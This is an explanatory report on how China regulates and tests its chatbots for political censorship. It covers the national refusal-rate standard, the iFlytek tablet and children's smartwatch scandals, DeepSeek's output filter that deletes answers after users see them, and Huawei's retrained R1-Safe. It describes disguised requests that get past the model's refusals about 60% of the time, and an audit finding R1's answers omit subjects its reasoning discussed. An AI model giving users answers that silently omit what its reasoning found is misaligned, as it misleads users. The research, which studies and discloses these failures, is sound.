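GB/T 45654-2025 is a national standard, but the State Administration for Market Regulation classes it as recommended, not mandatory. The 90% mark is in the main text, while the 95% and 5% marks for refusals are in an appendix "for reference". On refusals, the main text says only that a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. A company that wants its filing accepted would still be unwise to ignore the appendix, since the introduction describes the standard as support for filing and testing.

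The new standard drops or loosens some of the earlier rules. TC260-003 required anyone who built a service on another company's model to choose a filed model, which ruled out ChatGPT, and it banned training on information that China blocks. The corresponding chapters of the new standard contain neither clause. Under TC260-003, companies were also supposed to consider suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets each company choose the number, as long as it announces the rule.

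One addition covers models that run on a phone or other device instead of the company's servers. Because these models can work offline, where the company cannot monitor their answers, the State Administration for Market Regulation requires the device to carry its own keyword filter, keep a log, and download new keywords when it is online. Three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones.

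How strictly officials apply these rules is uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions, in a preface to its translation of the standard, whether China can enforce the more demanding parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

### What a pass mark allows

If users ask a chatbot a million questions that it ought to refuse, a model that refuses 95% of them meets the standard but still answers 50,000. Some of those answers will be harmless to the government, because a model can respond to a forbidden question by reciting the official position, and filters around the model will catch others. Even a few of the remaining answers could cause trouble, since ChatYuan became notorious because of only a handful of screenshots.

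Whether a model passes depends partly on which questions are sampled. With 300 questions, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 of them. A model that would refuse 93% of such questions in the long run falls short of the standard but would still pass about one test in ten. One that would refuse only 90% would pass about one test in 800.

A model that refuses all 500 forbidden questions in a test could still answer others. If *p* is its true failure rate, the share of forbidden questions it would answer in the long run, then its chance of refusing 500 in a row is (1 − *p*)^500, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.6%. A perfect score therefore rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 0.6%. A model just below that limit would answer nearly 6,000 forbidden questions in a million.

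With the minimum sample of 300, the limit rises to about 1%. To show with the same confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in 100,000 questions, a company would need to ask it about 300,000 without a single failure. This limits what anyone can conclude from very high scores, such as the nearly perfect one Huawei has reported for a model designed to avoid political subjects.

These calculations also treat the test questions as a random sample of what users will ask, even though the company writes them. Many are more provocative than everyday questions, which makes the test harder. But the standard also encourages companies to train their models on a bank of risky questions and then retest them, and it includes no instruction to keep those practice questions out of the final test. A model can therefore score well on familiar questions and still fail on new ones from users. The standard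 also includes no instruction to ask the same question more than once, although a language model's answers vary.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration announced a campaign against abuses of AI on 30 April 2026 and published the first results on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026). By then the authorities had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products, including websites, apps and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) adds that they had closed more than 26,000 accounts and removed nine open-source datasets. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and others had strengthened their safeguards, for example with systems that review images as well as text.

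The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps on the register in October, so most had probably never been registered. The published totals do not show how many had given forbidden political answers. The campaign also covered data security and faked video, and an app can be illegal even if it has never produced political content.

New rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect on 15 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had decided to withdraw the characters that users had created on their chatbots Doubao and Qwen. People had used the characters for role-play and language practice. An expert quoted in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) worried about lonely users losing touch with real people, not about politics. One chatbot of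 this type completed its filing in September or October, so the rules did not end such services altogether.

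## iFlytek's tablet and the children's smartwatches

China's August 2023 rules apply to AI that generates content. Over the following year, two scandals were reported as AI breaking the official line, but people had probably written the offending words in both cases. One involved a study tablet from iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, and the other a children's watch from the internet company Qihoo 360. Both products were state-approved only in the sense that the authorities tolerated their sale.

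### The essay about Lin Xiangru

In October 2023, a parent complained to iFlytek about an essay on a child's tablet. Tongzhou Old Cat's *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (2023) gives the essay's title as "Lin Xiangru". Lin was a minister in ancient China whom schoolchildren study as a model of magnanimity because he put up with a general's insults for the good of the state. The essay contrasted him with Mao Zedong, who it said had "no magnanimity" and did not think about the big picture, as translated in VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024). It also accused Mao of having "miserably tortured" former comrades during the Cultural Revolution, the violent political campaign he began in 1966. The Communist Party officially considers Mao "70% correct", so it accepts some criticism of him, but not this kind.

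School compositions often contrast a good example with a bad one. A language model could also have written such a contrast, but iFlytek's response suggests that the essay was more likely a stored text. Staff told reporters that it came from a third party and that they had permanently removed it, and permanent removal is possible only with a stored text. The chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that a supplier had provided the content for trial. According to Tongzhou Old Cat's account of his statement, the essay went onto the tablets before the review was finished.

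Customer service gave the parent a slightly different answer, saying that "this article has been reviewed". That could mean that iFlytek's reviewers had approved the essay before the complaint, in which case Liu's account was too generous to them, or only that someone had looked at it since.

Nobody outside the company confirmed any of this. Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao* says that the news agency could not verify the parent's account and that iFlytek did not respond to requests for comment. The company also had a reason to blame someone else, because it was launching version 3.0 of its language model, Spark, on the day the story broke. It had announced in August that its tablets carried version 2.0, so the tablet may have contained a model capable of writing such an essay.

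The supplier is still the more likely source. Customer service had treated the essay as an article with a review status before Liu gave his explanation, so he probably did not invent the stored text to protect Spark. Reuters quoted Liu on the supplier but concluded in the same story that the incident showed how unpredictable generative AI can be. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, later wrote that Spark itself "had to go back to the drawing board".

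### Why iFlytek's shares fell

On 24 October, iFlytek's shares fell by 10%, the most the exchange allows in a day, which reduced the company's market value by about 12 billion yuan ($1.6 billion). The technology news site TechNode reported that people believed the essay was the cause.

Weak earnings are the main alternative explanation for the fall in iFlytek's share price. The company's third-quarter report, *2023 年第三季度报告* (2023), gave a quarterly net profit of 25.8 million yuan, 82% lower than a year before. Profit for the first nine months was down 76%. Feng Yuchen's article for the Chinese business site Jiemian, *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*, put these figures first and mentioned the tablet as further bad news. The shares closed on Tuesday 42% below their June peak.

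The earnings report does not explain the timing well. It came out on the evening of Thursday 19 October, so investors had all of Friday and Monday to sell. Little in it should have surprised them, since first-half profit had already dropped by 73.5%. The 42% decline from the peak includes Tuesday's fall, so the shares must have been about 36% below the peak on Monday. Investors had been losing confidence for months, but something else probably made them sell so heavily on Tuesday.

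The launch of Spark 3.0 may have contributed. In August, the shares fell 8.6% the day after iFlytek released Spark 2.0, without any political scandal. But Liu had just sold about 40 million of his own shares, which could also explain that fall.

iFlytek's shares had also reacted to a viral screenshot before. According to Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023), they fell 4.3% one day in May after a picture circulated of an article, apparently written by a chatbot, that accused the company of violating users' privacy. Nobody had substantiated the accusation. The essay about Mao threatened iFlytek more directly, since the education business, which includes the tablets, had brought in 6.16 billion yuan in 2022.

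The essay therefore probably triggered the fall, while poor earnings made investors more willing to sell. It is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The timing of the scandal is also a little uncertain. Tongzhou Old Cat dates the first press report to the Tuesday, but Jiemian says the accusation was already a few days old.

### The watch that quoted a search engine

In August 2024, a parent in Henan province posted a 360 Kid's Smartwatch's reply to the question of whether Chinese people are the smartest in the world. The China Media Project dates the post to 21 August and VOA to 22 August. The reply began, "The following is from 360 search", which is Qihoo 360's own search engine. According to the reply, Chinese people have small eyes, small noses and big faces, so their heads look the largest of any race, and the stupid ones among them "are the stupidest in the world".

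The watch then cast doubt on the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing, which Chinese people call the Four Great Inventions. "Have you seen them? History can be fabricated," it said, and it credited Westerners with phones, computers, highways and tall buildings. RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch's Racist "AI Hallucination"* adds that the watch ended by asking how Chinese people could "have the face to boast" of being the smartest.

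Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, replied online that the watch ran software from May 2022. He said that it took its answers from public websites, not from AI.

The China Media Project gives two reasons to doubt him. Qihoo 360 was advertising the watch on the shopping site JD.com as having "AI voice support", and the company had a history of denials about the software on its children's watches. In 2014, according to RADII, it first denied that a watch had security flaws and later admitted the flaws.

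Neither reason is strong evidence of who wrote this answer. "AI voice support" may refer only to the software that turns a child's speech into text and reads the reply aloud, which a watch needs even if the reply comes from a website. RADII found advertising that also promised an AI chatbot, which is harder to reconcile with Zhou's denial. But a chatbot can rely on stored or fetched text, as XiaoIce mostly did. The 2014 episode is a good reason not to take the company's word for anything, so Zhou's denial needs support from other evidence.

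The watch's opening words are the best such evidence, because the parent posted them before Zhou had to explain the answer. They might be a label that the software attached to every answer. Even so, the rest of the answer reads like a forum argument, with phrases such as "I admit" and "Have you seen them?", and would be a natural reply to a post titled with the same question. The timing also supports Zhou, because the China Media Project found that the watch had been on sale since at least June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

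A language model can imitate a forum post, so the style alone proves little about where the passage came from. An older web page with the same text would show its source, but none of these reports identifies one.

Zhou made his explanation harder to follow by adding that even the latest AI hallucinates, meaning that it presents made-up information as fact. If the watch copied its answer from a website, it didn't make anything up, but RADII still put "AI hallucination" in its headline.

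### Little Genius and other devices

A similar complaint concerned Little Genius, a popular brand of children's watch also known as Imoo. According to Sixth Tone's *Over 20% of Children in China's Cities Use AI Devices, Report Finds*, a child asked one of the watches whether Chinese people are honest. The watch answered that they were "the most dishonest in the world, the most hypocritical", and that calling them people at all tarnished the word. The child's mother reported the answer, and the manufacturer removed the chatbot, which another company had supplied.

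A language model is more likely to have composed the answer in this case than in the others, because the watch had an outside chatbot and not just a search function. But Sixth Tone does not name the chatbot or explain how it worked, so it may instead have retrieved an insult written by a stranger, as the 360 watch apparently did.

The evidence on other devices is thinner. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* adds the electronics company Xiaomi to the list of manufacturers and reports that the companies blamed either third-party data or unofficial firmware, the basic software that runs a device. It also reports that one device denied the Nanjing Massacre, in which Japanese troops killed large numbers of Chinese civilians and prisoners in 1937 and 1938. The entry does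 not specify which company gave which explanation or which device denied the massacre. An AI program wrote the summary, so its details need better support.

The excuse about firmware could be true. A January 2026 investigation by the state news agency Xinhua found sellers on a second-hand trading site who offered to replace the software on children's watches remotely, after which a child could install apps meant for adults. A manufacturer has little control over a watch's answers after that. But the explanation is also convenient for a company facing a scandal, and the company would need to examine the watch in question to prove it.

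### What the manufacturers could have checked

iFlytek had the easiest task. The essay was probably a fixed text, and anyone who read it through would have noticed the attack on Mao. If Liu's account is right, the mistake was to let children open the essay before the reviewers had finished with it.

Qihoo 360's staff could not have read in advance everything its search engine might return, so the watch needed an automatic check on each answer. A list of banned words would probably have missed this answer, since the reported parts mention no leader or forbidden event. The passage had apparently also escaped censorship on Chinese websites.

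Restricting the watch to websites that China allows would not have been enough to keep its answers in line with the party either. Eric Liu, an analyst at the website China Digital Times, told VOA that an AI trained on leftist Chinese websites would praise Mao and condemn the market reforms of his successor Deng Xiaoping, which the party counts among its achievements. Liu was talking about training, but a device that searches those websites could repeat the same opinions.

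Little Genius could test its supplier's chatbot only by asking it questions, and it had previously failed to vet suppliers. *Apps pulled for content inappropriate for kids* (Zou, 2022, China Daily) reports that the company removed some apps from its store in July 2022 after parents complained. Children had been able to download games with violence and crime through its tablets. The games were all in English, which may have made them harder for Chinese reviewers to check.

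The question banks that China requires for generative AI would not have caught the essay or the search result, because they test what a model writes. The public still blamed the company that sold the device, regardless of who had written the text. "Don't you audit the third-party data you access?" one user asked Qihoo 360 on Weibo. Another blogger feared that outsiders had infiltrated the watch.

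Both companies turned to AI to fix the problem. iFlytek began using Spark's content review system to screen material for its tablets, and Zhou promised to upgrade the watch to "an AI version". This makes sense because a language model can detect an insult that contains no banned word, but an upgraded watch could also generate new insults.

Commenting on the watch, Alex Colville of the China Media Project told VOA that hallucinations are very hard to eradicate or even predict. Experts who spoke anonymously to the Beijing News made much the same point. They were right about language models, but a copied forum post is not a hallucination. Even if a model did write one of these texts, each scandal rests on a single reported text, without repeated tests to show how often the device would produce something similar.

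### Penalties and the official response

Liu said that iFlytek had punished both the supplier and its own staff, but the reports give no details of the punishments. Jiemian reported that many parents were still dissatisfied and called for a more effective solution. Zhou apologised and said that Qihoo 360 had removed the harmful material. The company's shares fell 3.7% the next day. RADII reported that the company had withdrawn the watch until it could update the software, but VOA found it still advertised on the company's website on 30 August.

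None of this coverage mentions a fine or an official order against either company. The watch drew little reaction online. The China Media Project counted barely four million views for Weibo posts about it, though perceived insults to China usually trend on the platform. Colville called this "suspiciously little traffic" in his newsletter *China Chatbot*. Weibo may have limited the topic's reach, but he offers no direct evidence of this, and many users were busy that week with the release of the Chinese video game Black Myth: Wukong.

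Officials dealt with children's devices mainly through general campaigns. In July 2024, a month before the scandal over the 360 watch, the internet regulator began one that covered harmful content in the devices' built-in apps. According to Xinhua, a two-month campaign in the summer of 2025 also covered the misuse of AI functions, and the authorities took action against some accounts, companies and platforms. Xinhua does not name them or mention political answers. Its investigation is mostly about addiction, hidden charges and leaks of personal data.

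When Sixth Tone reported on the Little Genius watch, China had general rules to protect minors online but none specifically for children's AI devices. A survey by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had found that 20.5% of minors in cities used such devices, compared with 8.1% in the countryside. Gao Yandong, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, told Xinhua that companies making electronics for children are also content providers and should bear more responsibility than ordinary platforms. Another legal scholar, Liu Junhai of Renmin University, wanted the authorities to check content suppliers' qualifications and make distributors jointly liable when careless vetting causes harm.

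## DeepSeek's answers that appeared and were deleted

It was often unclear whether a machine had written the offending text on the study tablet and the children's watches. There is less doubt with DeepSeek's chatbot, because users have watched it write forbidden sentences and then seen them disappear. The Chinese company released its app on 15 January 2025 and its R1 model five days later, according to its release notes (DeepSeek, 2026). R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working before it answers, and the app can show users both. The chatbot is state-approved in the sense that it is licensed as a public chatbot under the 2023 rules.

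### Why text appears before the filter removes it

A language model writes an answer in pieces, each about as long as a word. Checking the whole answer before displaying it would leave the user looking at an empty screen, so chatbot companies usually display each piece as soon as the model writes it, while a separate program scans the growing text for banned content. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the program in DeepSeek's app runs on the company's servers and can interrupt or overwrite an answer.

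DeepSeek did not answer questions from Reporters Without Borders about its moderation, but Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese company, has published instructions for a filter of this kind, titled *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs*. The customer's software cuts an answer into segments and sends each one for checking. An ID number links the segments of one answer, and a marker identifies the last one. The filter considers the surrounding text, because a segment that is harmless alone can be forbidden in context. Alibaba offers a faster version for customers who want each check to take less than 100 milliseconds.

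A filter like this can act only on text that the model has already written. In 2025, Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The scientists came first and did not trigger the filter. When the model wrote Liu Xiaobo's name, the filter detected it and the app removed the whole message.

The user saw only "Liu" before the text vanished. Liu is one of the most common surnames in China, so the surname alone is very unlikely to have triggered the deletion. The filter had probably processed the full name before it appeared on the screen. A comparison of the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin disappeared in the same way.

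### Deletions from January 2025 to November 2026

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested the app in Chinese and English within weeks of its release. Li (2025) reports in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* that the chatbot answered an English question about Taiwan's sovereignty with a 662-word analysis explaining that Taiwan operates in practice as an independent state. The app deleted it seconds later. An English answer about the camps in Xinjiang, which used the terms "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", disappeared after two seconds. The Chinese answer called the camps vocational training centres and contained nothing for the filter to delete.

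These English answers were complete when they disappeared, whereas the list of laureates broke off in the middle. The filter may therefore check the whole text again at the end, or it may have been slow. Li asked four more questions about Taiwanese politics in English and received a detailed answer to each, but the filter deleted only the one about political parties and missed the other three.

In early August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested against the official response to a bullying case shown in an online video, and police beat some of the protesters. The China Media Project typed "Jiangyou police" into DeepSeek's website. The model, a version of R1 released in May, began to write about the protests, and then the entire answer vanished.

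That model predated the protests, so its information about them must have come from a web search. The filter apparently covered the protests too, which the China Media Project links to the keyword lists that companies must update weekly. Internet users had already begun writing "soy sauce", which sounds like Jiangyou in Chinese, to get past censors, but DeepSeek also refused to discuss the "soy sauce bullying incident". Either the company had added the pun to its list or the model had recognized it.

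AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) documents the most recent example. On the night of 17 November 2026, the lab's testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. A few seconds later, they saved the visible reasoning, in which DeepSeek described the question as sensitive and in need of "factual and balanced information". DeepSeek had found 29 search results and opened five, including an academic article and a South China Morning Post report. It had also noted that the internet regulator's clean-up campaigns target the promotion of "extreme feminism".

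That was accurate, because the regulator had named this target in a January 2025 campaign. When the testers looked again, the filter had replaced the model's reasoning and answer with an apology and a suggestion to talk about something else. The testers put six questions to nine models in two languages, and text disappeared twice, but a test on a single night can't establish how often this happens. The saved text is much better evidence than a user's memory of an answer that briefly appeared.

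### What a deleted answer reveals about the model

A deleted answer shows that the model's training did not stop it from writing the forbidden text on that occasion. It does not always show that the model had learned the facts, since the material on Jiangyou and at least some of the material on feminism came from the web. The name of a 2010 Nobel laureate and an 800-word history of Tibet, which the app also deleted in Li's test, more likely came from pretraining, although a search could have supplied them too.

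A deletion does not reveal a sincere opinion that the company suppressed. The chatbot called the Dalai Lama a global advocate for peace in English but accused him of trying to split the motherland in Chinese. Both answers resemble what people commonly write in those languages, and the model had learned to produce either.

Deleting an answer after it appears is awkward for a censor because the user may already have read or copied it. Li advised people who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers quickly. Deletion also shows the user that the subject is forbidden, which regulators try to avoid by not publishing a full list of banned topics. But it keeps the chatbot fast, leaves nothing incriminating in the conversation, and lets the company add a name to the filter without retraining the model.

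### The 2025 audit of reasoning and answers

Users can see when an answer has been deleted, but they get no such warning when an answer leaves out important information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers to look for these omissions.

Researchers wanted to know how DeepSeek suppresses information, whether mainly through training or outside moderation, and what kinds of content disappear. They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a website that preserves articles deleted by Chinese censors. In February and March 2025, they sent each topic to R1 through DeepSeek's paid interface for software developers, with the request, in Chinese, "Please comment on this social issue in China". For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and global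 warming.

Outright refusals, with neither reasoning nor an answer, occurred on only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%). The interface returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of these topics and a blank for the other eight.

To find less obvious omissions, Qiu and colleagues counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer, then calculated the second number as a percentage of the first. If the reasoning contained four of the topic's words and the answer only one, the score was 25. On 72 topics (11.1%), the score was zero because the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none.

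Most of these 72 topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Law enforcement, politics and history had the highest rates of suppression, while environmental and technological topics had none. DeepSeek similarly omitted Zhang Zhan's name when Reporters Without Borders asked it twice why the journalist, who documented the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. Both replies praised China's judiciary as independent.

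None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero, but this is weak evidence of a difference, because a sample of 20 would contain no zeros about one time in ten even if 11% of ordinary topics also scored zero. The full range of scores is better evidence. Sensitive topics scored lower than ordinary ones, and the difference was statistically significant both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for general issues (p = 0.029). However, only the sensitive prompts contained the words "in China", so some of the difference may come from how DeepSeek handles any question about the country.

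Qiu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning. They gave the reasoning to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. The actual answers differed most from the expected ones on social rights, COVID-19 and politics. For 52 topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in the expected answer but not in the actual one. On general issues, the actual answers used "innovation" more often than the expected ones for 49 topics and less often for 17. Qiu and colleagues see this as a trace of propaganda, because "innovation" is one of the words the People's Daily uses most.

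This part of the audit is weaker. V3 received the reasoning without the original question, so it may have reviewed the text instead of answering. Many of the words missing from R1's answers are ones a reviewer might use, including "comment", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 also censors some subjects, so it is an imperfect guide to an uncensored answer. The word "innovation" is common in Chinese business writing as well as in the party newspaper.

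The audit shows that R1's answers sometimes drop a subject that its reasoning has just discussed. It does not show whether training or a filter is responsible, because DeepSeek had not explained whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer. The error messages must have come from software around the model, but answers that drift off topic could come from either such software or post-training.

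### Why the app, the paid interface and downloaded copies differ

People who test "DeepSeek" may be testing different products. In the app, the company adds web search and filters to the model. Developers can pay to send questions to the company's servers without using the app. Blocking there was light in early 2025, judging by the four error messages in the audit. A downloaded copy has none of these filters, so any remaining censorship comes from its training.

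On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek began selling developers the app's web search, "model safety" and other functions separately through the paid interface. A developer's chatbot may therefore behave more or less like the app, depending on which functions the developer adds.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written in February 2025, stated that censorship appeared to be absent when a downloaded copy of R1 ran locally. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) later found heavy censorship in the released model itself, in *R1dacted*. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 for 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

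Naseh and colleagues also assembled 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that other companies' models did not treat as unsafe. They then tried the questions in translation and on DeepSeek's other models.

| Model | Language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output | English | 0.15% to 0.3% |

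The smaller models may explain the early claim. DeepSeek built R1 using V3, which has 671 billion weights, far too many for a home computer. Someone who tried "R1" at home was probably running one of the small models and would have seen almost no censorship. DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 examples, few of which can have been political.

Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Whether a smaller model learns R1's refusals therefore depends on which of R1's answers developers use to train it.

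The censorship rates in *R1dacted* look incompatible with the audit, in which only about 13% of topics led to a refusal or an answer without any of the topic's words. This is probably because the two groups counted different things. When Naseh and colleagues asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 answered that Taiwan had always belonged to China. They counted that as censorship, and 97% of the censored answers in their collection were stock statements of this kind. The audit would not have counted the same answer, because it contains the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the higher rates came from the smaller models, but those models hardly censored anything.

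In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own service and through Amazon's cloud. They then measured how far the answers differed from those of other, mostly Western models. The answers from DeepSeek's service differed significantly, but those from the copy on Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither differed significantly.

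If R1's training produces most of its censorship, the copy on Amazon should have shown it too. The two studies used different questions, and a hosting company can run a model with its own instructions and settings, so either might explain the different results. DeepSeek's own service was censored in all these tests, but the results differ on how much of that censorship remains when another company runs the model.

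### What open weights mean for political control

DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change them. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the company can no longer delete that copy's answers or update its list of banned words. The China Media Project notes that a copy downloaded before a protest has no information about it, and nobody can send it the party's instructions on how to describe the protest. If the owner adds a web search, the copy can use foreign reports in its answers, and no filter in Beijing or Hangzhou will remove them.

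The regulator loses some influence too, because the 2023 rules cover services for the public and not someone who runs a model privately.

Political training remains in a model's weights when others download them, and this can benefit the Chinese government abroad. Qiu and colleagues warn that foreign developers may build products on DeepSeek's models without realising that they are passing on its restrictions. But outsiders can also change the training. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political limits, and the resulting model, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions in Naseh and colleagues' test. Huawei, by contrast, retrained a DeepSeek model to be stricter about politics.

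DeepSeek now treats a downloadable model as a separate risk. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model through the app or the paid interface does not include permission to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company must test such models without its own service's safeguards, since other people will run them that way. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode does not list forbidden political opinions among the risks, so the policy may limit how capable the published models are without making them follow the official line more closely.

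### DeepSeek's newest models

Newer models still treat criticism of China differently from other political subjects. For *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026), Quelle, Bright and colleagues asked models to write social media posts supporting various claims. The claims included 50 uncontroversial ones, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and 50 that were accurate but critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The researchers worded each request in four ways.

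DeepSeek's V4 Flash wrote posts without softening the claim for 96% of the uncontroversial requests but only 18% of the critical ones. For V4 Pro, the figures were 96% and 41%. Both gaps are far larger than any Western model's in the test. Quelle and colleagues counted softened posts as failures to comply, so the remaining responses were not all refusals. All the requests were in English, and the results can't show whether training or a filter was responsible.

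From the government's point of view, these models are restrained but unreliable. V4 Pro wrote the critical post in about two in five cases, while under China's testing standard a model should refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions. The comparison is rough because the standard applies to services for the Chinese public and uses different questions.

The July figures may already be out of date, because DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro in August and two versions of V4.1 Flash in September and October. The test on feminism is more recent, and shows that in November 2026, almost two years after the app's release, DeepSeek was still deleting text after users had seen it.

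## Models built to stay on message

DeepSeek built general-purpose models and limited their political answers through training and filters. Two other Chinese projects treated safe answers as a main purpose. In 2024, a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator, announced its own chatbot, based partly on the ideas of Xi Jinping. In 2025, the private technology company Huawei and the public Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 to refuse harmful and politically sensitive requests more reliably. They published the model's weights instead of launching a licensed service.

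### How Huawei retrained R1

Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe on its WeChat account on 18 September 2025, during its annual conference in Shanghai. According to Baptista's Reuters report, DeepSeek apparently took no part. Huawei did not need DeepSeek's help or permission, because R1's license lets anyone change the model.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the guide that accompanies the model's code, outlines the method. The developers assembled training examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples included safe replies and the reasoning that should lead to them. The developers trained R1 on this material, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Finally, they tested the model's safety and general ability.

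The examples of reasoning matter because if the developers had corrected only the model's answers, it might still have discussed forbidden subjects in its reasoning, as the original R1 sometimes did.

Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its Ascend chips, which compete with those of the American company Nvidia, so the project also served as advertising for Huawei's chips. The developers retrained the full-size R1, not one of the small models derived from it. Running the retrained model takes at least eight Huawei servers, far more than a private user is likely to own.

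### What the 40% measures

Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common kinds of harmful content, including toxic speech, politically sensitive material and incitement to illegal acts. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) puts the number of categories at 14. The figure covers all the categories together, though several news stories presented it as a score for avoiding politics. If it were an average of 99% across 14 equal categories, the model could have failed on 14% of the political questions and been perfect on everything else.

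The model did much worse when users disguised their requests. Baptista wrote that its success rate "dropped to 40%", and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model ‘Nearly 100% Successful’ at Avoiding Controversial Topics* similarly said that its ability to avoid such conversations fell to 40%. The figure is the share of disguised requests the model deflected, though a quick reader could take it for the share that got through. Jackson wrote more clearly that the model achieved "over 40% success against" disguised requests.

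Jackson also seems to have worked from Huawei's Chinese text and not just from Reuters. Her article gives details that the Reuters story lacks, and its "1,000-calorie cluster" makes sense only as a mistranslation of a Chinese phrase that can mean either "a thousand cards" (chips) or "kilocalorie". Her account is therefore good evidence that the 40% figure is the share of disguised requests the model resisted, which means nearly 60% succeeded.

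That is a high failure rate for a model built to refuse. If each disguised request had an independent 60% chance of success, a user who tried three would get at least one forbidden answer about 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one may resist similar ones, but a persistent user would still have a good chance. R1-Safe would probably pass China's refusal test, which has a 95% pass mark, if the questions were plain, but fail if many were disguised.

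Huawei also gave an overall score of 83%. If this is a weighted average of the results on plain and disguised questions, the plain ones had a weight of about 72%. With equal numbers of each, the score would have been about 70%, so the overall figure depends heavily on the share of disguised questions in the test.

The company compared its model with the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B, and reported a lead of 8% to 15%. If these are percentage points, the other two models scored between 68% and 75%, and the retraining improved R1 by at most 15 points.

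It is unclear how much of that gain was political. The original R1 already censored most of the plain political questions in Naseh and colleagues' test, so it had little room to improve on them. The gain may have come mostly from other categories, such as toxic speech, or from disguised requests. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rated the model's built-in safety as only moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a discussion of dangers such as instructions for making explosives. Huawei's scores combine this kind of safety with obedience to the censors, so an improvement in one can look like an improvement in the other.

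### The Xi Jinping Thought chatbot

On 20 May 2024, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration announced a new language model built by the regulator's research institute. The model's material included "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", the official name for the president's political doctrine. According to Fortune (2024), the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal called it "Chat Xi PT".

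The institute described a bot more ordinary than the Xi imitator its nickname suggests. It could outline reports, summarise documents, answer questions and translate between Chinese and English. Butts, in *New Chinese chatbot was trained on President Xi Jinping's philosophies on socialism*, imagined citizens asking it how to be better socialists. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports that the bot used seven databases, six of them mostly about information technology. Their names, as Butts translates them, begin with "Network Information", which is probably a literal rendering of the Chinese term for the regulator's own field of internet policy. The bot seems to be an office assistant for people who write about internet policy, with Xi's doctrine included in its training material.

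The reports say that the institute trained the bot on these databases, but Butts notes that the institute started from a pretrained Chinese open-source model, so the bot had already learned to write. Users could choose which database the bot drew on for an answer, which suggests that it used retrieval.

### What a small approved library can do

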